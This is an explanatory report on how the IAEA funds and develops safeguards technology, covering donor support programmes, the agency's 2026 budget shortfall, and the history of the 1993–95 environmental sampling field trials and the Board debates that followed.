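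ABACC started developing this method without a request from the IAEA. It had its own inspectors and its own reasons to want easier sampling, so it was also a user of the method. ABACC is an observer in the IAEA's support arrangements, while Argentina and Brazil each have a full support programme.

To validate such a method, scientists have to show that the pellets do not change the measured enrichment. The laboratory would calculate the wrong enrichment if the pellets held one isotope slightly more strongly than another, or if uranium from an earlier sample remained in the equipment. The natural test is to sample the same gas with both the old and new methods and compare the results. Testers also need to repeat this at different plants, since pressure, equipment and operators' habits vary.

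By June 2025 the method had reached working plants, and the IAEA reported that it was continuing in-field verification activities for the method in three states. It mentioned this work alongside laboratory quality control and the development of new analytical techniques, which suggests that it was still gathering experience with the method. Wider use would depend on the chemistry, on plant operators agreeing to the sampling arrangements, and on laboratories being ready to handle the pellets.

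The IAEA can also avoid shipping some samples from enrichment plants by using a system called COMPUCEA to measure their uranium content and enrichment on site. The IAEA says the system removes the constraints of shipment and lets it detect undeclared production sooner. The two methods might therefore compete in some places, because inspectors who can get an adequate answer on site have less need for a sample that travels well. A laboratory sample remains useful when they want a more detailed analysis.

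The Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device followed a more typical route through the support programmes. Power plants keep spent fuel under water, and the fuel's radiation makes the water glow with what is called Cherenkov light. The pattern of this light helps inspectors see whether someone has removed some of the rods from a fuel assembly. The IAEA calls this a "partial defect", and it is harder to detect than a missing assembly because the assembly still appears to be in place.

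The new device does part of this work autonomously. The IAEA says it makes verification more accurate and reduces the time staff spend at the pond, which lowers their radiation dose. It can also be used where a cover over the pond makes inspection difficult. Sweden and Finland supported tests at several nuclear facilities, and Australia's programme developed computer-vision software to help the device operate by itself. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised the device for checking spent fuel stored underwater, and staff have since used it at several facilities.

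The IAEA's account gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy improved. But the project shows why having many partners can be useful. Different countries provided the test sites and the software, and the IAEA could combine their contributions in one instrument without owning a spent fuel pond.

Authorisation can also be limited to particular facilities. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised software that uses deep learning, a form of AI, to review surveillance camera images from seven facilities in Canada, and had validated it for one in Japan. A program trained to recognise fuel containers in one building may miss them under different lighting or from another camera angle, so success at one site does not show that it will work at all the others.

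### What the research costs

States' spending on the IAEA's research has no simple total, because some states give money while others pay their own laboratories or lend staff. The IAEA cautions that new equipment and software, access to nuclear facilities and the work of outside experts "cannot be easily tallied". Any figure that counts only cash therefore understates the extrabudgetary share of safeguards funding.

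The United Kingdom reports spending over £5 million on more than 35 tasks from April 2021 to March 2024, or about £1.7 million a year and very roughly £140,000 per task. These are modest sums for a government, although the cost probably varied widely between a short consultation and the development of an instrument.

The United States has long been a major source of extrabudgetary money, and nuclear-news reports that China has become a significant one. Late dues from these two countries caused the IAEA's cash shortage in 2026.

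The IAEA publishes the cost of planned safeguards work that its regular budget does not cover. This was €45.7 million for 2018–2019, €65.6 million for 2020–2021 and €69.1 million for 2022–2023, an increase of about half in four years. These figures are based on the department's plans, not on what donors later provided, so the increase could reflect more ambitious plans as well as a tighter budget.

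Safeguards equipment used to be the department's largest expense after staff, but by 2022 information technology had overtaken it. Software needs updates and security fixes throughout its life, so it is a poor fit for a donor who wants to pay once for a finished product.

Equipment remains expensive to replace. At the end of June 2025 the department had about 55,600 registered items in use at its headquarters and in 59 states. They had cost more than €259 million. With buildings and other infrastructure, the department's assets were worth €313 million. The IAEA expected that, from the late 2020s onwards, replacing them would cost more than past contributions. A donor that pays for a new camera system also creates a future replacement cost, which may fall due when a different government is in office.

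#### Late payments in 2026

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the total regular budget at €442.1 million, which covers safeguards and all the agency's other work. The agency said its members were still feeling the effects of a "difficult global financial situation" when it prepared the budget. Even when a budget is approved, the agency may not receive all of the money.

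The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the annual dues, roughly $250 million according to nuclear-news, and both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board of Governors that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments came soon. According to the article, such uncertainty can force the agency to postpone or abandon planned work.

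The IAEA can do little to make members pay. A state loses its vote in the agency's governing bodies only when it is more than two years behind. This has prevented long defaults, but a large contributor can pay many months late without penalty, while the IAEA still has to pay its staff.

American support for verification bodies also looked less certain in the autumn of 2026. The US was reportedly limiting its funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, even though the State Department had identified both as serving US national security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*).

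Late dues could affect research even when a separate donor pays for it. A laboratory may finish a detector on time, but the IAEA still needs staff to test it and inspectors to try it at a plant. If the agency is short of cash, it has good reason to put this year's inspections ahead of an instrument that might help in five years.

The department wants steadier voluntary funding. Under an initiative called SGPartnerships, it is asking some states to become "sustaining" donors that support a particular area, such as training or laboratories, over a long period. It also wants contributions from new kinds of partners and is exploring a fund that could accept money, services or equipment from private companies. Companies might supply expertise that governments lack. But the IAEA would have to be careful with companies that sell equipment to the facilities it inspects, or that hope to sell it to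 the IAEA.

### The dispute over dependence on donors

Critics of voluntary funding worry most about influence. nuclear-news warns that such funding can upset the balance of interests among members, weaken the agency's neutrality and give donors disproportionate influence over its priorities. Governments that hold down the regular budget may then offer money for the projects they prefer. That would give them more control than paying higher dues, because members decide together how to spend the regular budget.

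The IAEA's planning system offers some protection against donors setting its research priorities. IAEA staff rank the needs and write the proposals, so a donor that follows the procedure is supporting work the agency requested. The priorities are public, so others can see if a government ignores the top 17.

This protects the IAEA from unwanted projects better than from neglect of its needs. The secretariat can ask for help with its most urgent problem, but it cannot make anyone provide it. The IAEA labels its 2026 priorities by subject because it recognises that partners may wish to support particular areas. Comparing the proposals that states accept with those they turn down would help measure how far donors distort the programme, but the IAEA's 2025 report gives the number of tasks in progress and not the number of refusals.

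Some of the top priorities are unlikely to interest researchers. They include replacing worn-out laboratory instruments, preparing to recover from a cyberattack and making it easier for states to submit their reports. If the laboratory's instruments fail, the IAEA cannot analyse the samples its inspectors have collected, but a donor might prefer to pay for equipment that carries its country's name, such as a robot.

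Donors also help shape how the IAEA decides where to inspect. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped it define a model of a secret nuclear facility, including how long such a facility would take to process enough material to cause concern. The IAEA uses such estimates to work out how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon, and it inspects more intensively where that time is short. An error or bias in the model could therefore affect states that had no part in making it.

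The contributors included Brazil, Russia and the United States. This range is reassuring because it would be hard for any one government to shape the result unnoticed. The IAEA also explained the new procedure to 25 members of its Board and other interested states and asked for their comments. According to the IAEA, the procedure applies the same standards to every state and hardly changed the total number of inspections. However, experts from politically different countries can still share assumptions, since most of these countries have large nuclear industries.

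A fairly small group of partners supplies the technology. The IAEA has more than 180 members, and only about one in eight has a support programme. Much of the equipment work in its 2025 report involved the United States, Germany, Sweden, Finland, Australia, Canada or the European Commission, partly because they have suitable laboratories and facilities. A country without a nuclear industry could give money but could not offer a spent fuel pond for a trial.

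Having many support programmes therefore does little to address the concern about concentration. If one large donor withdrew, 23 programmes would remain, but they might not have the same specialists or be able to take over its tasks. An inspected state may also distrust an instrument that a rival government developed. The IAEA has another support programme look for weaknesses in new equipment, which helps, but the reviewers usually have to come from the same small group of technically advanced countries.

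Donors also pay to develop some tools without paying to maintain them. But some partners stay involved through several versions, as they did with the laser curtain and the surveillance software. Germany has done the same with portable radiation analysers. By mid-2025 its programme had delivered a new version of the software for the next handheld model, and the IAEA had a contract for producing the device. Such continued involvement makes it more likely that someone will still understand the instrument when it needs repair.

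In other cases, the IAEA has tried to reduce the risk by estimating the lifetime cost of equipment. It also requires software from support programmes to meet the department's technical standards, so that its staff can connect the software to other systems and keep it secure. These measures make future costs easier to see, but the IAEA still needs money to cover them. Its forecast of replacement costs suggests that the problem will get worse unless contributions rise.

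A dedicated research budget financed from dues would solve some of these problems. The secretariat could fund work on an unpopular need without finding a willing government, and it could promise to maintain a tool for longer than one donor's budget cycle. The secretariat would still need states to provide nuclear facilities for testing. Because the United States and China owe nearly half of the dues, research would also remain vulnerable to decisions by those two governments. In a year like 2026, the research budget might be one of the first things the IAEA cuts to keep inspections going.

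## The field trials of environmental sampling, 1991 to 1995

Environmental sampling entered safeguards after the 1991 Gulf War, when traces in dust and soil helped inspectors expose a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The IAEA then tested the method in 12 field trials at known nuclear sites between September 1993 and March 1995. The agency's member states supplied the sites, most of the laboratories and much of the money.

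### Sampling in Iraq

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that no nuclear material had gone missing from a state's declared facilities. They usually could not enter other buildings, even those next door to ones they regularly inspected. The agency assumed that national intelligence services would discover any secret plants, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress. Inspectors did not notice Iraq's weapons programme, even though it began at Tuwaitha, a research centre where they were already safeguarding some facilities.

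The agreement that ended the war gave the United Nations the right to inspect every Iraqi nuclear facility, declared or suspected. By the time the IAEA's inspectors arrived, Iraq had removed much of the most incriminating equipment and invented explanations for the rest. The inspectors wiped dust from machinery and walls and collected soil, plants and water. In their first eight inspections they took 464 samples of non-nuclear material, including pieces of steel and concrete, and 389 samples of nuclear material. Donohue and Zeisler (1992) wrote in the IAEA's magazine that some of these samples required new methods of analysis. The laboratories also had to work quickly, because each set of results helped inspectors decide where to look next.

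Some of the uranium did not match anything Iraq had declared. Its isotopes showed that someone had enriched uranium, which outsiders did not know Iraq could do. More surprisingly, some of the uranium contained so little uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, that it could only have come from separation with lasers or electromagnets. The United States had used electromagnetic separation for the Hiroshima bomb but soon replaced it because it wasted so much energy, and experts took some time to accept that Iraq had revived it. After three inspections, the samples and other evidence forced Iraqi officials to admit to the programme.

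The inspectors also learned how easily traces can mislead. A scientist from an American laboratory had apparently carried particles of nuclear material from home and left them at several Iraqi sites, where colleagues unknowingly collected them. The samples also contained caesium from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The concrete of one building contained 25 parts per million of natural uranium, almost enough to be worth mining.

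IAEA staff believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have revealed Iraq's weapons work. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that Iraq might then have kept the work away from safeguarded sites. Moving it would have made the programme more expensive and perhaps easier to detect in other ways, so sampling could have been useful even if it found nothing at Tuwaitha.

The IAEA soon used similar techniques in two other countries. In South Africa, the techniques helped confirm that the government had accounted for the material from its abandoned weapons programme. In North Korea, they helped the agency conclude that the country had reprocessed fuel in ways that did not match its declaration. All three cases were exceptional, and the IAEA still had to find out whether sampling would work in ordinary inspections.

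### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of outside experts who advise the IAEA's Director General, recommended a range of improvements to safeguards. According to *IAEA monitoring field trials workshop*, an American account of the inspectors' training, the group suggested that environmental monitoring needed further assessment and development before anyone could fully judge its value. In June 1993 the Board of Governors asked for concrete plans to assess, develop and test the group's proposals.

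The secretariat responded with Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and its two-year deadline. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), the programme was to evaluate the technical, financial and legal aspects of a full set of new measures and present proposals early in 1995. The IAEA wanted the proposals ready before April 1995, when members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were to meet to decide the treaty's future.

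The programme had seven tasks:

1. work out what existing safeguards cost
2. look for ways to save money
3. test environmental monitoring
4. test other ways to strengthen safeguards, including wider access for inspectors and closer work with national authorities
5. improve the analysis of information about states' nuclear activities
6. train staff in the new measures
7. combine the results into proposals

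Much of the programme dealt with cost because the safeguards budget had not grown for nine years. Any new measure would have to be cheap or replace something else. Under the second task, for example, staff estimated that remote monitoring equipment at 79 facilities would save the agency $1.3 million a year after an initial outlay of $6.25 million. The equipment would take almost five years to pay for itself, if it did not break down often.

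Twenty member states took part directly by hosting trials, doing development work through their support programmes or lending experts. Much of this help went to the fourth task. Inspectors made 25 unannounced visits in four countries, asking to see places beyond their normal access points. The planners had allowed two hours between an inspector's arrival at the gate and entry to the requested place. No inspector waited longer than that, and in most trials they got in within minutes.

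States also tested a longer declaration that covered nuclear research, the purpose of each building on a site and plans for future work. Preparing a first version took Canada two person-months and Finland three person-weeks. Inspectors needed the declarations to interpret environmental samples, since an unexpected trace is suspicious only if nothing the state has declared could explain it.

For the fifth task, experts drew up a model of every known route to a nuclear weapon. It divided enrichment into nine processes and listed the signs of each, such as special equipment, large power lines and traces in the environment. Analysts could then compare a trace from a sample with import records or scientific papers that suggested the same process.

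### How a trace identifies a process

The traces that escape from a nuclear process are hard to remove. The Fiji Times reported in 2018 that Stephan Vogt, head of the IAEA's environmental sample laboratory, compared them to the splatter from cooking, some of which remains however well the cook cleans up. Amounts far too small to harm anyone can still be large enough to measure.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. An enrichment plant divides it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream with less, called depleted uranium. A plant that leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste needs 6.75 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram of fuel-grade uranium containing 3 per cent, and 5.75 kilograms of depleted uranium are left over. The presence of either enriched or depleted uranium is a sign of enrichment, because almost all uranium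 in nature has the same isotopic proportions.

Uranium that leaks from equipment in an enrichment plant is enriched to whatever level that equipment has reached. It reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, which settle on surfaces. The dust in a plant can therefore contain particles from every stage of enrichment, from waste to final product. If a plant is supposed to make reactor fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, particles well above 20 per cent would suggest that it has at some time made highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons.

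Rarer isotopes provide further clues. Uranium-236 forms in uranium inside a reactor, so finding it at an enrichment plant means the plant has handled material recovered from used fuel. The proportion of uranium-234 can help identify the enrichment method, because lasers and electromagnets separate it from uranium-235 and the other common methods do not.

Reactors leave different traces. Splitting uranium produces isotopes such as caesium-137, and neutrons striking the steel of a reactor produce cobalt-60. Uranium-238 also absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, and the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of the heavier plutonium isotopes it contains. The proportions of the plutonium isotopes help a laboratory tell whether plutonium came from power-reactor fuel or from the atmospheric bomb tests that spread it around the world.

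Most of this material stays sealed in metal tubes while a reactor is running. Reprocessing plants chop up the used fuel and dissolve it in acid to extract the plutonium, which gives gases, liquids and particles many more ways to escape. Reprocessing and enrichment are therefore easier to detect than a reactor.

### Bulk and particle analysis

A laboratory can analyse a sample in two ways. In bulk analysis, it measures all or a large part of the sample, often after dissolving it, and obtains an average. In particle analysis, it picks out individual particles and measures each one.

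Suppose a swipe has collected 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural and one contains 90 per cent uranium-235. The average uranium-235 content would be about 0.79 per cent, compared with 0.70 per cent for natural uranium. Bulk analysis could detect this difference, but 1,000 slightly enriched particles could give the same result. Measuring the highly enriched particle on its own would reveal material suitable for a weapon.

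That particle is hard to find. The IAEA based its cost estimates on measuring 20 particles per sample, and 20 particles chosen at random from 1,000 would have only a 2 per cent chance of including the right one. Laboratories working for the US Air Force improved the odds by fixing the particles to clear plastic and putting them in a reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium and plutonium atoms. The fragments left tracks in the plastic, which the laboratories could use to locate the particles worth measuring under a microscope. A highly enriched particle leaves many more tracks than a natural one of the same size, because these neutrons mainly split uranium-235.

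Environmental sampling needs very little material. In the mid-1990s, good instruments could detect about 5 million atoms of uranium, and could measure all the isotopes in a sample of about 5 billion atoms, or roughly two trillionths of a gram. A plutonium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains around 10 billion atoms, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002).

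Particle analysis was much more expensive, as these averages from the laboratories show.

| Analysis | Average cost per sample |
|---|---|
| Particle analysis, 20 particles | $10,000 |
| Water samples | $3,000 |
| Bulk analysis by mass spectrometry, which separates isotopes by weight | $2,000 |
| Other bulk methods | $400 |

In *IAEA safeguards in the 1990s*, Pellaud and Hooper, both senior officials in the IAEA's safeguards department, thought that bulk analysis, the cheaper method, could be used to choose which samples should undergo particle analysis. Their reason was that the two methods had given matching results on the same trial samples. But the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the methods gave about the same results in direct comparisons of samples rich in particles. Bulk analysis gives an average for the whole sample, and that average is most likely to hide something when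 only one or two particles are suspicious.

Bulk analysis covers more of the sample than particle analysis and may pick up material that a search for particles would miss. By 2016 the IAEA typically sent samples for both kinds of analysis at the same time, so it no longer relied on a bulk result to decide whether particle analysis was worthwhile.

### How the trials worked

Eleven countries invited the IAEA to hold trials, and Japan hosted two. The trials covered the main steps in making material for a weapon. Five were at enrichment plants, two at reprocessing plants, and the others at reactors and research centres.

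| Dates | Host | Type of site |
|---|---|---|
| 13–27 September 1993 | Sweden | Reactors and a research centre |
| 27–29 October 1993 | Hungary | Reactor |
| 22–25 March 1994 | United States | Enrichment |
| 11–15 April 1994 | Japan | Reprocessing |
| 11–19 April 1994 | South Africa | Enrichment |
| 26–29 April 1994 | Australia | Research centre |
| 6–13 May 1994 | Argentina | Enrichment |
| 17–20 May 1994 | Indonesia | Research centre |
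| 20–24 June 1994 | South Korea | Research centre |
| 26–30 September 1994 | United Kingdom | Reprocessing |
| 5–6 December 1994 | Netherlands | Enrichment |
| Mid-March 1995 | Japan | Enrichment |

The inspectors took most samples in or near the facilities. They wiped surfaces inside and outside buildings and collected soil, vegetation, river and sea water, sediment, and aquatic plants and animals. Each material records a different period. Pine needles are sticky, so they hold particles well, and a plant may accumulate traces for weeks or years. Sediment can preserve a much longer record, but a river may have laid down a given patch all at once. The trials did not include high-volume air sampling or any gas sampling.

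The American trial was also a training course. Inspectors came to the former K-25 enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in March 1994 and learned in a classroom how to collect each type of sample. They then split into three groups to practise in and around the site, according to *IAEA workshop and field trial at the Oak Ridge K-25 Site*. Most of the ten or so inspectors who took part in the trials trained there. Sweden and Hungary had already held their trials, so the agency was still teaching its staff the method after it had begun to test it.

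The IAEA coded the samples before sending them to laboratories, as it still does. This protected the host's secrets and made it harder for analysts to adjust their findings to fit their expectations. The agency also split samples and sent the parts to different laboratories. Besides its own, it used laboratories in Australia, Canada, Finland, Hungary, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each host could analyse a parallel set of samples itself, which gave it a way to challenge the results.

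Pellaud and Hooper reported that different laboratories obtained consistent results from the same samples. This is good evidence that the measurements were right but weaker evidence that the samples were uncontaminated, because if an inspector had brought a particle to the site, every laboratory that found it would measure it correctly.

The trials depended heavily on the United States, which paid for most of the laboratory work and spent $6 million to $8 million over three years supporting them. Its national laboratories did many of the bulk analyses, and its Air Force did most of the particle analysis, with a precision few other countries could match. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the IAEA would keep its credibility only if other countries also contributed money and technology.

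### Results at enrichment plants and laboratories

The IAEA needed each host's permission to publish results. It had completed reports on nine trials by the end of January 1995, but detailed public accounts covered only those in Sweden, South Africa, Australia and Argentina. Because hosts controlled publication, the published results may look better than the full set.

South Africa's Pelindaba site had two closed enrichment plants, one that had produced highly enriched uranium for the country's nuclear weapons and another that had made fuel for power reactors. Swipe samples contained particles of depleted, natural, low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, a mix that matched the site's history. Even vegetation from well outside the facilities carried traces of enrichment.

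The swipes at Pelindaba gave similar results whether inspectors took them in the process area, in auxiliary rooms or outside the buildings. People and air currents had evidently spread the dust. An operator could therefore keep inspectors away from secret equipment and let them sample a corridor instead, and the IAEA would lose little information.

At Lucas Heights in Australia, inspectors sampled a building that had housed a small research programme on centrifuge enrichment. The Australians had shut down and dismantled the equipment 14 years earlier, yet the swipes still showed low-enriched and depleted uranium. In other laboratories on the site, where staff made a medical isotope, swipes showed which materials had gone into the reactor and which products had come out.

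Some of the uranium sampled at Lucas Heights contained as little as 0.3 per cent uranium-235, below the level the Australians had declared. When the IAEA followed this up, the Australians explained that early tests of the centrifuges had used depleted uranium as the starting material, so the waste was more depleted than usual. The inspectors had not known this before the sampling.

Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant was a harder test, because it had enriched uranium to only 1.2 per cent, not far above the natural 0.7 per cent. Inspectors took swipes at five indoor locations, collected soil and vegetation at nine places, and sampled a river upstream and downstream of the plant. Particles from the swipes, vegetation and soil clearly showed the depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium the inspectors had expected.

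The most surprising finding was plutonium at the old enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Enrichment plants do not make plutonium, and an inspector who found it in an uncooperative country might have suspected secret reprocessing. The plutonium had arrived as traces in uranium recovered from used reactor fuel at Hanford in Washington State, which Oak Ridge had enriched many years before.

The finds at Oak Ridge and Lucas Heights are the best evidence from the trials that sampling can reveal activities inspectors do not know about. They are stronger evidence than a result that confirms a declaration, because nobody had told the inspectors what to expect. But neither host had tried to hide the activity, and both could explain it afterwards from records or memory.

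### Results from rivers, coasts and open country

Sampling at a distance gave more mixed results. In Sweden, inspectors collected water, sediment and marine life at 30 places near five coastal facilities, including three power stations with ten reactors in total. They found traces of reactor operation, such as cobalt-60, up to 20 kilometres away, depending on how local currents carried and mixed the water.

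Near the Swedish research centre, a large volume of filtered sea water yielded a tiny amount of plutonium. Its isotopes showed that it had spent a long time in a reactor, which was consistent with the centre's studies of used fuel. The only plutonium in sediment from other places came from bomb tests. The laboratories could therefore distinguish a local source from the worldwide background, at least where the two had clearly different isotopes.

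Samples taken off Japan gave only limited results because the sea had heavily diluted the traces. Streams and rivers were better places to sample because they carry less water and an inspector can follow a trace upstream. Enrichment plants were difficult to detect in water, even when inspectors filtered large volumes, but were easier to detect using lichen and moss.

In Hungary, the background was harder to separate. Inspectors found more caesium in river sediment downstream of a reactor than upstream, which suggested that the reactor had leaked. But Chernobyl had also spread caesium unevenly over the region. Caesium from leaking fuel should have come with cobalt-60, as in Sweden, but the laboratories found none. Poor sampling was another possible explanation. The question was still open when the Office of Technology Assessment wrote its study in 1995.

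Large reprocessing plants were detectable from much further away. Vegetation 30 kilometres from Dounreay in Scotland showed clear evidence of reprocessing, and a very sensitive instrument detected iodine from Dounreay and Sellafield, in north-west England, in samples taken in Canada. These plants released far more than a small secret plant would, so the distances do not show how far away a secret plant could be detected.

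The results led the IAEA to favour swipes. A swipe is only about 10 centimetres square, whereas a soil sample can weigh a kilogram. Inspectors can also easily take several swipes from the same spot. The IAEA Bulletin adds that soil, water and plant samples usually come from some distance away from the buildings, where the traces are weaker, while inspectors already have access to the buildings.

### Contamination and false alarms

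A laboratory found a single particle of uranium enriched to 30 per cent in samples from one site, which the published accounts do not name. Nothing at the site could explain it. A previous visitor may have brought it in, perhaps on clothing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the most probable explanation for most of the anomalies in the trials was contamination, either from an inspector or from the places where staff prepared the samples.

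Swipes from a corridor are informative because particles travel on shoes, sleeves and tools, but particles from another country can arrive in the same way. More sensitive instruments do not help, because they also detect more of the stray particles.

The trials took place among friendly parties, so a stray particle caused only delay. In a dispute, an inspected state could blame any damaging particle on the inspectors, and after Iraq it could cite a real example. A state might also deliberately spread misleading material to confuse investigators, but this could prompt a bigger search. The IAEA would therefore need several consistent traces, or fresh samples that gave the same result, before making a serious accusation based on particles.

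Some laboratories were also not used to such strict standards, and contamination occurred several times. Pellaud and Hooper nevertheless wrote that the sampling methods had "proven effective in preventing cross-contamination". Both accounts can be right if the procedures worked but people did not always follow them. Neither gives the number of contaminated samples, which a state would want to know before agreeing to let such evidence count against it.

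The remedies were mostly simple. The collector and the assistant could not swap roles during the day. They had to clean a trowel after each use and might need new disposable suits and overshoes every day. The IAEA kept some samples in reserve to check any strange results later. The clean laboratory it was building at Seibersdorf with American help was not ready in time for the trials.

### The price of routine use

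The IAEA used the trials to estimate the cost of a permanent programme. For 1,000 samples a year, it expected to spend about $5.2 million: $3.5 million on analysis, $0.7 million on running the clean laboratory, and $1 million on planning, collection and interpretation. Particle analysis, the most expensive method, would account for $2 million of this for only 200 samples. The total therefore depended more on how many samples received particle analysis than on how many swipes inspectors took.

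The agency hoped to recover some of the money by making fewer visits to reactors. Inspectors visited many power reactors every three months to check that nobody had removed used fuel, from which a state with a reprocessing plant could extract plutonium. In 1993 these visits cost about $7 million directly, and over $16 million with a share of overheads. If environmental samples gave good evidence that a country had no such plant, missing fuel would be a less immediate danger and inspectors could come less often. Doubling the interval to six months would save about $3 million a year.

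The Office of Technology Assessment identified a weakness in that argument. A state could build a reprocessing plant and leave it unused, with no releases for inspectors to find, until it was ready to make weapons quickly. It could also send its fuel to another country. Both plans would involve delay and a risk of discovery. A new plant, for example, normally needs a period of testing, which would release traces. The Office still thought fewer inspections could be justified, but only if the IAEA also watched the country's politics and gathered information more widely.

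Sampling could cause problems for the hosts. Operators who had told neighbours that their plant released nothing might have to explain why inspectors had found plutonium outside the fence, even in harmless amounts. Traces could also reveal how a company ran its enrichment process. Countries with advanced laboratories might not want to share methods they had developed for their own intelligence work.

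The trials also had a legal use. Existing safeguards agreements let inspectors use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". In 1995 the IAEA secretariat argued to the Board that the trials had shown short-range sampling to be technically feasible, and that inspectors could therefore take environmental samples wherever they already had a right to inspect.

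### Hidden sites

In every trial, the inspectors knew where the nuclear site was and had a good idea of what went on there, so they could choose sampling points to suit the wind, the river and the type of plant. The laboratories received coded samples, but the IAEA staff who interpreted the results could compare them with the host's account of its activities. None of this would be possible with a secret plant in an unknown place.

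The hosts were also volunteers, and none was trying to defeat the method. A government with something to hide could fit better filters, store liquid waste, trap some of the gases and restrict who moved between buildings. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a small, carefully built enrichment plant with such filters, producing enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, "could be quite difficult to detect". A small reactor would also be hard to find, especially where fallout or medical isotopes had already contaminated the area.

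To find such a plant, inspectors would have to monitor a whole region. One way is to sample rivers, and the IAEA was already sampling 50 places on Iraqi waterways every two years. But a small plant may release little liquid, and a dry country may not have enough rain to wash particles into a river. Air sampling avoids this problem, but releases may come in short puffs, for example when workers chop up a batch of fuel, and the wind can carry them past a monitoring station or in another direction. A useful network would need many stations, frequent visits and many laboratory tests, followed by weather modelling to trace any find to its source.

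The IAEA therefore limited its conclusions to known sites. It called sampling an "extremely powerful tool" for gaining assurance that there were no undeclared activities "at and near" nuclear sites, and left the search for hidden sites to later work. Sampling at known sites could still make a secret programme harder, because a state could no longer safely share buildings, staff and equipment between its civilian and military work. It would have to build separate facilities, which would cost more, though the trials had not shown that inspectors could find them.

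A later study, completed in 1999 with several support programmes, examined how a search across hundreds of thousands of square kilometres might detect a hidden plant producing 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski reported in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* that air sampling appeared to offer the best chance of detection per sample, though a network could be expensive even in the best conditions. This result depended on assumptions about how much a plant would release and how much the natural background varied, and the participants wanted to check them in a small field trial before going further.

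## From field trial to routine sampling, 1995 to 2026

IAEA inspectors began taking environmental samples as a routine part of safeguards in January 1996, ten months after the last of the 12 field trials. In those ten months, the Board of Governors debated the method twice, and the secretariat worked on a laboratory, trained inspectors and began consulting member states. At first, the Board allowed sampling only at places inspectors could already enter. It has apparently never allowed the IAEA to sample whole regions in search of hidden nuclear facilities.

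### The Board's decisions in 1995

In March 1995 the secretariat asked the Board to confirm four principles. Two were that safeguards should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and that inspectors needed more access to information and sites. According to the IAEA's record of his opening statement, Director General Hans Blix told the Board that accepting the principles would not commit it to any specific measure.

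Most governors agreed with the general aim, but Brazil objected that the first principle gave existing agreements a new purpose. In its view, states had agreed to let the IAEA verify that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but not to prove that they were hiding nothing.

The chairman proposed a compromise text that noted some governors' reservations about greater access to sites and said the Board "endorses the general direction of Programme 93+2", without deciding on any measure. China and Brazil found that phrase vague or unnecessary, and the Philippines insisted on an extra sentence about countries with other kinds of safeguards agreement, including the nuclear-weapon states. The United States suggested a vote. After a 40-minute break for private talks, the Board accepted the chairman's text with two small changes, according to the IAEA's records.

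For the June meeting, the secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures it believed existing agreements already allowed, and Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority from each state.

Sampling appeared in both parts because the division depended on where inspectors took a sample, not how. Under Part 1, they could swipe surfaces at a facility's "strategic points", the agreed places that routine inspections cover. They could also take samples when checking a facility's design or a state's first declaration. Under Part 2, they could swipe a workshop elsewhere on the same site, or a research centre with no nuclear material.

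The Board took note of Blix's plan to start the Part 1 measures soon and urged states to cooperate, but it did not formally approve Part 1. It acted on the understanding that the secretariat would consult each state about the arrangements and any concerns. Kuhn and colleagues later wrote that the Board had approved environmental sampling in 1995, but the Board's wording was weaker and left room for negotiation with each state.

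Part 2 took longer. Brazil and India wanted government experts to work out the details, rather than have states accept or reject a finished text. In June 1996 the Board set up a committee open to all member states. Its negotiations began in July and led to the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997.

### The governors' concerns

Cost came up repeatedly. The secretariat estimated that by the third year Part 1 would involve about 500 samples and cost $2.6 million annually, and that Part 2 would double both figures. Finland considered the increase in the safeguards budget very modest, while Pakistan thought the same estimates showed how expensive the method was. The British governor remarked that delegations had apparently read the same document and reached widely different conclusions about the method's cost.

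India wanted the Board to wait until it knew the price of the whole package. India pointed out that the IAEA had not been able to fully carry out its existing safeguards programme in 1994, even after diverting money from other work. The Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries, asked for an assurance that the money would not come from technical cooperation, through which the IAEA helps members use nuclear technology. The secretariat expected to pay for most of the new measures by redistributing resources, and its proposed safeguards budget for 1996 included $1 million to start environmental sampling. That was less than 40 per cent of the eventual yearly cost of Part 1, so the secretariat planned to introduce sampling gradually.

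Pakistan also disputed the claim that existing agreements allowed sampling. The agreements required the IAEA to take account of technological developments, but Pakistan's governor said sampling was a whole new concept. He argued that a jet engine might count as a development of a propeller engine, but an aircraft was not merely a development of a train. Blix replied that the secretariat should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied, but he thought sampling at places open to inspectors met that test and should start without much delay.

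Other countries worried about what the samples might reveal. China wanted the IAEA to hide the origin of samples from outside laboratories. India feared that samples could "fall into the wrong hands" and reveal activities unrelated to nuclear programmes. South Africa, which spoke without being a Board member, said that the confidentiality clause in existing agreements would not be enough once the IAEA held so much more information.

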